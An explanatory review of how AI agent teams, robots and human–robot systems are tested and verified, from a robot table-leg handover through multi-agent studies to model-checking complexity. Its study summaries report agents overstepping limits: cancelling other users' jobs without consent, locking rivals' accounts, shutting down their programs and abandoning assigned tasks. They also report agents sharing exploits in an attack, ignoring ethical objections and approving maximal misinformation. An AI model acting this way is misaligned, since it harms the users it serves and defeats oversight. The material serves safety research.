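# Testing and validating AI systems that interact with each other, with robots and with people

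## What has to be shown before an interacting AI system or robot can be relied on?

Engineers test and validate a system to find out whether people can rely on it. Established methods are mostly sufficient for a single program with well-defined inputs, or for a robot arm behind a fence. Interacting systems, such as AI agents that work in teams, robots that share a floor with other robots, and machines that work within reach of people, are harder to test. Their outcomes depend on how the parties affect one another, and testing one party alone misses much of this. The methods for testing these interactions come from software engineering, robotics, formal logic and the study of human behaviour.

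### Handing over a table leg

BERT 2, an upper-body humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, helps a person assemble a table. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) identified the most critical moment of the task as the robot handing the person a table leg, and listed the requirements this handover must meet.

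The person sends a start signal. BERT 2 picks up the leg, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person answers aloud (in the laboratory an operator relayed the answer by pressing a key) and then pulls gently on the leg while looking at it. The robot then checks three conditions. A motion-tracking system estimates whether the person's hand is on the leg and, from their head, whether they are looking at it. Changes in the position of the robot's fingers indicate whether the person is taking the weight. If all three conditions hold within a time limit, the robot lets go. Otherwise it keeps its grip and ends the handover. BERT 2 is an *agent*, a system that perceives, decides and acts towards a goal, in software or in a robot body.

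The robot must not let go of the leg before the person is ready. Webster and colleagues, drawing on robot safety standards, also require that the hand not close when the person is too near, that the robot start at restricted speed, and that its hand move slower than 250 mm per second within 10 cm of the person. These are *safety properties*, which state that something bad never happens. A robot that never moves satisfies all of them, and the software newsletter Computer Things points out that such a system is safe in this sense but achieves nothing. The requirements must therefore also include *liveness properties*, which state that something good eventually happens, such as the robot handing over the leg if the person is ready.

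The distinction between safety properties and liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually, comes from the computer scientist Lamport. He was working on programs made of several processes running at once. Most of these programs were meant to keep running, so the older kind of proof, that a program finishes with the right answer, did not suit them. A safety failure happens at a definite moment, but no finite test can show that a robot will never let go of an object, because it might let go a minute later. Engineers therefore add a deadline, as Webster and colleagues did, so that a timed test can show whether the robot meets the requirement. Webster and colleagues also set a required success rate of 95% of attempts for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory. The robot succeeded in about 88% of attempts, so it met only the laboratory requirement.

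A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must do and must never do. Writing one is hard because even a simple word like "ready" has to be defined exactly before someone can program a check for it. In the handover study, one automatic check counted the person as ready whenever the three sensors reported so, which ignores the possibility that the sensors are wrong. The formal model of the task counted the handover as a success once the robot had released the leg, although the person might then drop it.

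Those two shortcuts show why engineers separate verification from validation. *Verification* checks that a system, or a model of it, meets its written specification. *Validation* checks that the system does what its users and surroundings need, which the specification may have missed. NASA's guidance for systems engineers puts the distinction as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" The engineering body IEEE makes the same distinction. A robot that releases the leg on cue to someone who cannot hold it passes verification but fails validation. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system in a stated use. The US standards agency NIST defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim.

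How much evidence is needed depends partly on the *state space*, the set of all situations that the system and its surroundings can be in. The person may or may not be looking, pulling or touching the leg with a hand, which makes eight situations. In each one, each of the three sensors can be right or wrong, which brings the total to 64, not counting time, the robot's pose or the person walking off.

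Some of these situations are much riskier than others. Lacking data, Webster and colleagues at first assumed that each sensor is right 95% of the time. If the errors are also independent, the robot wrongly lets go about once in 8,000 readings when the person is not looking, touching or pulling, because all three sensors must err at once. The chance rises to about 4.5% per reading when the person is looking and has a hand on the leg but has not yet taken the weight, because one wrong pressure reading is then enough. The risk is therefore highest when the person is nearly ready, and a tester who tries only the clear cases will miss it. A model checker, which explores every state of a formal model to see whether a property holds, will find it if the model includes sensor errors.

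### Three kinds of interaction

The handover is an example of *human–robot interaction*, which covers any task in which a person and a robot share space, contact, information or control. A *multi-agent system* consists of several agents whose actions affect one another's situation or results.

Those agents may be purely software. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems, gives the example of a delivery-routing agent and an inventory agent that cause delays by issuing conflicting shipment instructions, though each agent's instructions may have been sensible on their own.

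The agents may also be robots. One case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) is a competition set in a simulated warehouse, where a floor robot, a robot hanging from a ceiling gantry and four driverless vehicles carry out picking and assembly. These machines can conflict physically, since two may need the same stretch of floor at the same time. The warehouse also contains a human operator, so the robots interact with a person as well as with each other. Researchers used the simulation to monitor whether the gantry robot kept its distance from the operator.

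An engineer can in principle inspect and change both sides of an interaction between two software agents, or between two robots from one supplier. In a handover between a robot and a person, only the robot has a specification, so the engineer controls less of the interaction.

### What the fence did

For decades factories avoided most of this problem by keeping people and moving robots apart. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how, in January 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him. Most industrial robots are fairly simple machines, often just an arm that carries out its programmed movements whatever is in the way. If a fence surrounds the arm, engineers have to show that opening the gate cuts the power, but they don't have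 to predict what the arm will do when a person comes near.

That argument assumes that people will use the gate. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, hopped over a fence of this kind and accidentally activated the arm. His colleagues did not know how to turn it off. In 1984, three weeks after a one-week robotics course, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. The back end of the robot, which he had apparently thought was safe, crushed him. An interlock can meet its specification and still fail to protect someone who goes around it, which is a failure of validation. Such failures occurred long before anyone put machine learning into a robot.

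A fence can't separate a robot from a person during a handover, because the task requires contact. Manufacturers also want more flexible production, which, as Webster and colleagues note, means that people work near robots and sometimes physically guide them. Without the fence, the state space again includes every situation that the fence used to exclude.

Programmers wrote BERT 2's rule for letting go, and anyone can read it, but many newer systems learn their perception, and some of their decisions, from data. Farrell and colleagues observe that such components lack explicit, interpretable semantics, which leaves little for a traditional checker to analyse, and that they are highly sensitive to their training data. A vision system may have been trained on too few images of people carrying umbrellas. A driving system may mistake a person pictured on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian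 crossing the road, and reading the code will not reveal that error because no line contains it.

### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto and colleagues ask which parts of ordinary software testing still apply when the software acts over many steps. They call such software an *agentic system*, meaning that it pursues a goal through a series of actions, keeps some memory between steps, and uses tools or delegates work. The *trajectory* then has to be acceptable. They write it as a sequence of triples (sₜ, aₜ, mₜ) from the first step to the last, where s is the state of the system and its surroundings, a is the action taken, and m is a record of circumstances, such as which tool the agent called. If a table leg swings past a worker's face before reaching the worker's hand, the trajectory is bad even though the ending is good, and a test that checks only the ending would pass it.

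They find five mismatches between what classical testing assumes and how these systems behave. One is the *determinacy* mismatch: classical testing assumes that a repeated test gives the same result, but an agent can take different routes from the same starting point. For example, a customer-support agent might apply different refund procedures to equivalent complaints. One good run is therefore little evidence that the next will be good, and testers have to decide how much variation they will accept.

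*Decomposition* is the assumption that a system is sound if its parts are sound and pass a limited set of tests of how they fit together. With agents, failures often arise from how the parts interact. For example, a clinical program might extract findings from records, classify urgency, and then draft a note. An error in the extraction passes undetected into the later stages, even though each of them may handle its own input correctly.

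The word "ready" was an earlier example of the *specification* mismatch. Classical requirements define which output belongs to which input, but a goal like "escalate appropriately" is partial and depends on the context. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a robot that must be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate. Nobody can check that requirement until someone has defined what counts as polite in a particular corridor.

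The *environment* mismatch arises when testers hold the surroundings fixed, which leaves out live services, changing data and people's reactions. A warehouse agent that performs well on clean data might route forklifts into a restricted area when its sensor data are corrupted. The last mismatch concerns *time*. Classical testing establishes correctness before release, but evidence about an agent can become outdated afterwards. An agent that plans rehabilitation sessions may become less reliable because the encoding of therapy slots has changed, even if no one has changed the agent.

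Most of these examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents, and Mirto and colleagues say that trajectory-level evidence from deployed agents is scarce. They also concede that several of the difficulties are old. Testers of concurrent software have long dealt with results that vary from run to run, and engineers of computer-controlled machinery with delays and stale readings. They regard only three difficulties as new or newly severe. Agents have such an open-ended choice of actions that nobody can list the acceptable trajectories in advance. The natural language that agents and tools exchange serves as an implicit contract, and its meaning can change without anyone noticing. The third difficulty is that memory makes an agent's behaviour depend on its history.

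The concession seems right. BERT 2's handover task has none of those three features, but it still runs into the specification and environment mismatches because one party to the task is a person. A team of language-model agents has both the old problems and the new ones.

Older methods such as component tests, fault injection (causing faults on purpose to see what follows) and control over changes are still useful, within limits. But on this account, none of them is enough by itself to get from claims about the parts to a claim about the whole. Research effort is also uneven. Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with behaviour on tasks, 47 with multi-agent problems and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. One reviewer did all the screening, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution, but validity over time came last, or tied for last, in nearly all of the review's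 alternative counts.

### Where reliance is already justified

*Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022) reviewed 195 studies and found very limited evidence that the methods worked in industry. Many of the studies had no rigorous measure of how effective or thorough their method was.

Farrell and colleagues are more encouraging, but they conclude that the clearest successes tend to be in constrained settings, such as closed factories or warehouses, where engineers can limit a robot's environment, tasks and interactions tightly enough to support strong claims. Such a limit is usually called an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system's makers claim it works reliably. It can restrict people as well as places. DAISY, an assistant for hospital emergency triage, takes input from real clinicians and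 real sensors, but its developers have not yet evaluated it with real patients. A maintenance robot for solar farms works inside a fence and has little to do with people. Household robots work around adults, children and pets, where trust and adaptation are much harder.

This is the judgement of about 30 specialists, not a count of deployments. The report is dated June 2026, but the workshop behind it took place in June 2024, so the discussions predate much of the current generation of AI agents. The report describes self-driving cars on public streets, an apparent counterexample, as relatively controlled experiments in certain cities, and adds that accidents still happen.

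Farrell and colleagues also argue that checking reliability should start with the requirements and continue through monitoring after deployment. They add that nobody has yet settled how to combine proofs, simulations and physical trials into one convincing argument. If designers limit autonomy clumsily, the system may be safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous, much like the robot that never lets go of the table leg.

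In the handover study, Webster and colleagues tested only what they call the typical use case, in which the person knows the robot and intends the handover to succeed. The study did not cover a worker on a first shift, or one who has turned to answer a colleague.

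## Why can agents that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Two delivery robots meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. Each is programmed to wait until anyone else who needs to come through has passed. An engineer who tests either robot with a person, or with an older robot that never gives way, will see it behave correctly every time. But when the two robots meet each other, each waits for the other and neither moves again, which computer scientists call a *deadlock*.

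Neither robot has broken its rule, and they never collide. But the liveness property fails because neither robot ever gets through the door. The separate tests showed only that each robot gets through if the other party eventually goes first, which a robot with the same rule never does. Engineers can fix this by giving one robot priority, or by letting each robot go after a random wait so that one of them moves first. Priority works only if both robots agree on who has it, so someone has to check the priority rule for the pair.

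### A counterexample with three capabilities

A pair of agents can also violate a safety property that each agent satisfies alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a very small example.

The model consists of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a database, and rules for which capabilities together make another one available. If an agent holds a set of capabilities A, the *closure* of A, written cl(A), contains A and everything the rules add when applied repeatedly until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

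Now take three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and a single rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f.

- One agent holds only u₁. The rule also needs u₂, so it adds nothing, and cl({u₁}) = {u₁}. This agent is safe.
- Another agent holds only u₂. For the same reason cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, and this agent is safe too.
- Together they hold u₁ and u₂. The rule now applies, so cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which contains the forbidden capability.

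Suppose u₁ is the ability to read a hospital's patient records, u₂ is the ability to send email outside the hospital, and f is the ability to leak the records. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but the two can do it together if they can pass files to each other.

The failure depends on a rule that requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, anything the pair could reach would be reachable by at least one agent alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough. Real systems have rules with several conditions, so showing that neither agent can reach f alone does not, in general, show that the pair cannot reach it.

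Spera adds that better component design cannot repair this, which seems too strong. A designer who knows the rule can withhold u₂ from every agent. But the designer then needs to know about the whole system, and also loses every harmless use of u₂. (Engineers have a more refined version of this approach, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each part states what it assumes about the others.)

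Spera grants that the mathematics behind the theorem is old, and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. The theorem also does not establish how often such failures happen. The paper reports that 42.6% of recorded runs in which AI agents used several tools contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed two or more other capabilities at once. But most such steps are ordinary. In the paper's example of booking a trip, finding the best price requires the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. The figure therefore shows that the structure behind the counterexample is common, but it does not measure how many of those runs were unsafe.

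In at least one real attack, agents became more capable by using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

The counterexample concerns what agents can do. The behavior of language-model agents also depends on *alignment training*, which teaches a model to act as its developer intends, for example by being honest and refusing harmful requests. Developers mostly test the results of this training on one agent at a time.

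Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether this good behaviour continues in a team. They used five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the task into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message one another. For comparison, a single agent on the same model did the whole task.

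The agents' job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them for patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and the instructions stated that a missed case is fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

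No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treats no one unnecessarily. To stay within budget, it can treat at most 14 patients, half of those who need it. The agents therefore have to choose between the goals, and the safety score is the share of sepsis cases their program catches.

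Teams running Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single Mythos Preview agent, which means they missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

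Results on the other software task suggest that more capable models don't always behave worse in teams. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, about 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The agents had to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of it misinformation. The goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to attract at least 5 million views. Neither goal was achievable with a full list, even on its own. The 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views, and any list of 50 had to include at least five false articles, or 10%, because only 45 were genuine.

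The study also included ten consulting tasks, in which teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote proposals for clients. The tasks included harmless requests, such as managing a hospital's costs, and harmful ones, such as getting around sanctions. A Claude model graded the proposals against Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones.

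An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's behaviour alone, or even from how the same kind of team did on a different task.

### Nobody's job

Social psychologists call the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else *diffusion of responsibility*. Bystanders at an emergency sometimes behave this way. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their agents. They had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and then tried to fix it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation.

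With Mythos Preview, the teams did worse than the single agent at all three stages. Each coder had its own module to finish, so the teams were less likely to run the assembled program and see the harm. Agents that did see it were less likely to attempt a fix. Some left it to another agent, some argued that it did not need fixing, and some carried on.

Users often want an agent to keep to its own task. The researchers point out that models learn to follow instructions closely, and that an agent can also cause harm by taking on work outside its assignment. But no agent's assignment included the safety of the whole program.

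A regression suggests that these three behaviours together explain 84% of the gap between the single agent and the team on the sepsis task. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher. The difference falls to 18 points after adjusting for whether anyone tested the whole program, and to 17 after also adjusting for whether anyone noticed the harm. Adjusting for whether anyone tried to fix it as well brings the difference to 4 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On the news task, the three behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, which is not statistically significant, so most of that gap must have another cause.

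Even the sepsis result needs some caution. The researchers assigned runs to team designs at random, so the design caused the difference in scores. But they did not control which runs included testing or fixing, so testing and fixing may partly reflect some other difference between runs. The model that labelled the transcripts also had information about how well each program had done. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the result, but the result may still have influenced its labels.

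The same pattern may have appeared outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation has no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm in the attack mentioned above. This is weak evidence at most, since an attempt may have left no trace.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams as safe as the single agent. Extra reviewing did not reliably help, whether it was done by the other coders, separate reviewers or the manager. Asking reviewers to concentrate on safety made little difference. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either, perhaps because this still didn't settle which of them would act.

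The most reliable remedy combined a *safety lead* with a safety specification. The safety lead was one of the coders, who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows by how many percentage points each arrangement beat the plain team on the sepsis task.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and document |
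|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 11 |

The lead made the agents more likely to test the whole program and fix the problems they found. The document did not, and the researchers infer that it instead made the coders more cautious within their own modules. On the news task, the combination again worked best, though Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind the single agent. In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead alone brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent.

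### Is the single agent a good standard?

A small gap between a team and a single agent shows that the team is about as safe as the agent, but the agent itself may not be very safe. The gap for Sonnet 4.6 was 1 point, yet its teams scored 18 points higher than the single agent when they had a safety lead and a document. The single agent must therefore have been missing many sepsis cases as well.

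Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent as the target because it sees the whole problem and has had alignment training. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but it doesn't establish how many missed cases are acceptable at what cost, because catching cases conflicts with limiting cost and nobody told the agents which matters more. A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treats everyone catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient, four times the budget. A hospital would have to decide what trade-off it wants and test the team against that, which is the old problem of writing a good specification.

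The study also covers only Claude models, so it can't show whether teams of other models behave the same way.

### Do better models close the gap?

The sepsis and news tasks come from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combined them with ten consulting scenarios based on US federal enforcement cases. Teams running Opus 4.1 did better than a single agent on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well the consulting proposals followed Claude's constitution.

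Leaving out refusals removes only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams in the consulting tasks, even though single agents refuse more often and a refusal gets a perfect score. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams, and the teams averaged 0.38 out of 1 while the single agents averaged 0.72. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to the AI grader, which may prefer cautious wording.

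The transcripts show how a team can go wrong even when some of its members behave well. In the consulting teams, some agents emailed their colleagues with ethical concerns. Colleagues with narrow tasks ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the objectors, so the proposal was developed without them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although its own ranking program was more balanced.

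Shen and colleagues then repeated the tests with the newer Opus 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Two GPT models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap, but this is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when it worked alone and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

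Better training may not solve the problem, despite the Opus 4.5 result. The later study found gaps of about 35 points on the sepsis task with the newer Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Even for Opus 4.1, which both studies tested, the sepsis gap was 15 points in one and 5 in the other. Team setup seems to matter a great deal, and an improvement in the model may not carry over to a different team.

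### Agents that serve different people

The agents in these teams all have the same goal. Increasingly, though, agents will interact because their users share something, such as a calendar or a budget. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, using up to five models from three developers. In all four settings, the teams produced worse results for the group than the coordinator did.

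In one setting, four to sixteen researchers had jobs to run overnight, and their shared budget of AI usage could not cover all the jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value without messages and 30% when they could message one another, compared with 64% for a coordinator. Larger teams were also more passive. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

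GPT and Qwen agents often had the opposite problem. They cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher than runs without interference, so a tester who looked only at the group's total score would have preferred them.

In another setting, a clinic with a full calendar, each patient had an agent. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine appointment and rebook the person who lost it. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams did this in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. In 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but no agent had booked the patient in time. As with the robots at the doorway, the main failure was that no agent took a necessary action.

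In a third setting, users' agents placed a group food order or made a joint booking, and one user had a special request. In some scenarios the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the teams did. In at least 94% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that made it either belonged to the requester or had been sent the request. But the request had reached that agent's working context by the time it ordered or booked in only 47–67% of those runs.

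A simple software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages helped here. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed met the request on a second try, compared with 46% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without it. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. A lead did help with the shared budget, where no agent had taken responsibility for setting priorities, so the remedy has to fit the cause of the failure.

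Some of these results concern efficiency more than safety, but the clinic and medication scenarios show how easily inefficiency can become a safety problem. The researchers also used Claude models to judge whether agents had consented to losing their jobs, and did not check those judgements against human ones.

### Copies of one model make the same choice

The robots at the doorway got stuck partly because they were identical. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which copies of one model made the same decision at the same time. When 30 agents started work on a computer game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, which did little harm. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million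 requests, and the system accepted 117.

In a smaller experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents with nine pending jobs chose between an option that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. When the agents saw a record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger option in all 24 trials. They completed six jobs, when using both options would have completed eight. Choosing the larger option is reasonable for any one agent, so testing one agent alone would not reveal the problem.

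People in the same position tend to vary more. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave a shared warning to groups choosing between roads. The agents responded similarly, which kept costs high for the whole group. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower costs than groups of agents alone, but the agents fared worse than the people when they made up much of the group. The study recommends testing whole populations of agents, because responses that look plausible individually can add up to a poor result.

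A mixture of models might be less prone to this, but it brings a different risk.

### Weaker members and team structure

To save money, a strong agent can hand part of its work to a cheaper model. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how this affects a team's resistance to false information. A strong lead agent answered questions using a collection of files in which the researchers had planted a false record. In one test of 180 questions, the lead accepted the false answer once when it read the files itself and 20 times when it relied on a weaker helper. The helper itself accepted it 22 times. A helper as strong as the lead added no errors in that test.

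The title slightly overstates the result. In a harder test, the helper alone was wrong 136 times and the team 75 times, so the team did better than its weakest member, though far worse than the lead alone. Even so, we would learn little about the team from evaluating the lead agent.

A team's structure also affects its safety. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams that differed in their roles, communication and memory. Most team designs were more vulnerable than the single agent. The researchers' explanation is that when a team splits up a harmful task, each specialist may see only a harmless-looking part. But some designs were safer than the single agent, and none was safest for every kind of task. The better-aligned models mostly stayed safe whatever the design.

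Some of the more vulnerable team designs were also slightly better at ordinary tasks. A developer who picks the best-performing design could therefore make the system less safe, and the usual performance tests would not detect the problem.

### When teams do better

Teams sometimes do better. Some sepsis teams with a safety lead scored well above the single agent. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams with clearer instructions succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator, although the coordinator did not have the extra instructions.

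Teams of agents can also search more widely. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and coordinate through a shared forum. Using Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the team used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at about the same rate for the computation used. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so each group found some that the other missed.

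Discussion among agents has mixed effects. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams tend to average the views of experts and non-experts, which makes their answers worse. This averaging also makes it harder for a hostile agent to mislead the team. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts chose it almost every time.

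More recent models also seem better at ending conflicts. Anthropic told three agents to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Every model it tested began to sabotage its rivals, for example by locking their accounts or repeatedly shutting down their programs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. In several of those runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned the tasks their users had given them.

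## How much harder does verification become with each added agent?

A robot on a floor of 20 by 20 cells, facing north, east, south or west, can be in 400 × 4 = 1,600 states. Adding a second robot makes 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.56 million joint states, because each of its states can occur with each of the first robot's. Every further robot multiplies the total by 1,600. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

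| Robots | Joint states | Time to visit them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 2 microseconds |
| 2 | 2.56 million | 3 milliseconds |
| 3 | 4.1 billion | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 6.6 trillion | 1.8 hours |
| 5 | about 10¹⁶ | 4 months |
| 6 | about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 530 years |

A computer a thousand times faster would not quite make up for the extra work of verifying one more robot. The table also leaves out speed, battery charge, messages in transit and anyone walking past.

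### Model checking with two robots

Two robots are still easy to verify. Suppose each robot can drive forward one cell, turn left, turn right or wait at each step. The model checker begins with the starting state and records the states reached by each of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of moves. It then does the same for each new state, skipping any already recorded. The search ends when no new states appear, after at most 2.56 million states and about 41 million transitions.

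Engineers write the requirement in a *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In computation tree logic (CTL), one of the most common, the requirement that the robots never collide could be:

AG ¬(cell₁ = cell₂)

A means "on every path", G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not", so the formula means "whatever happens from here on, the two robots are never in the same cell". If the search reaches a state that breaks the formula, the checker prints the moves that led there, which show the engineer what to fix. If the search ends without finding such a state, the formula holds in every possible run of the model, which no number of test runs could establish.

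This formula misses some collisions, though. Two robots facing each other in neighbouring cells can both drive forward and swap places. They are never in the same cell, so the checker reports no violation, but real robots would collide head-on.

### Five robots on a laptop

In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) solved that problem by making the cells smaller than the robots. The robots were 40 cm square and the cells 25.5 cm wide, so the outlines of two colliding robots would overlap in at least one recorded step. Five robots had to cross a floor of 50 by 50 cells on intersecting routes. The researchers checked a formal model of the robots, then programmed the same robots in ROS2, a widely used robotics framework, and ran them in simulation.

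Five robots, each able to face eight ways, had about 3 × 10²¹ possible combinations of position and heading. In the three set-ups that turned out to be safe, the checker visited only 15,747 to 20,554 states, and one of these checks took half a second. Each robot followed a planned route with a given start, goal and speed, which ruled out nearly all the combinations.

The checker found a collision in three other set-ups. One resembled the case of the two polite robots at the doorway. All five robots drove at the same speed, well under the limit their sensors allowed, and waited equally long when blocked, so they tended to reach crossings together. The checker found a collision after 6,816 states, but only two of five simulation runs ended in a collision, so a tester who ran the simulation once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

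Ten robots gave 434,615 states, and with longer routes or more robots the checker ran out of memory on a 16 GB laptop. Each check covers only one combination of starting positions, goals and speeds. The evidence that the model matches the robots comes from five simulation runs per set-up, with no tests on physical robots.

### The cost of combining programs

Trinh and colleagues may have run out of memory because of their tool or because the problem itself is hard. Complexity theory can partly answer which, since it describes how the work grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. A *polynomial* algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like n² or n³, for example, which computers can often manage. An *exponential* algorithm may need 2ⁿ steps.

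The complexity of verification depends on what counts as the input. If the input is a complete list of states and transitions, checking a CTL formula takes polynomial time in the size of that list. But the list for five robots has 10¹⁶ entries, so engineers instead write five short programs and let the computer combine them.

For that kind of input, model checking is *PSPACE-complete*. The original proof is in Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (1999). PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and "complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on verifying language-model agents, explains that this result measures the work against the size of the component programs.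 Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems or proved that none exists.

### What a group of agents can force

CTL can express what can happen and what must happen, but not which agents can bring it about. If two robots block a doorway, an engineer wants to know whether either robot could have prevented it alone.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL, a logic for such questions. The formula ⟨⟨robot 1⟩⟩ F through₁ means that robot 1 has a strategy for eventually (F) getting through the door, whatever everyone else does. At a narrow doorway this is false, because robot 2 could stand in the opening forever. The formula ⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩ F through₁ is true, because together they can get robot 1 through. So the two polite robots could have succeeded at the same doorway with better rules.

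Alur and colleagues proved that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. This result requires that every agent see the full state of the system and that the input list every transition. Five robots with four moves each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint moves in every state, so a model with about 10¹⁶ states has about 10¹⁹ transitions.

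In *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (2006), van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge say the polynomial result may be misleading for this reason. They studied a compact modelling language, simplified from one that a real ATL checker uses. For models written in it, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some inputs provably need more than polynomial time.

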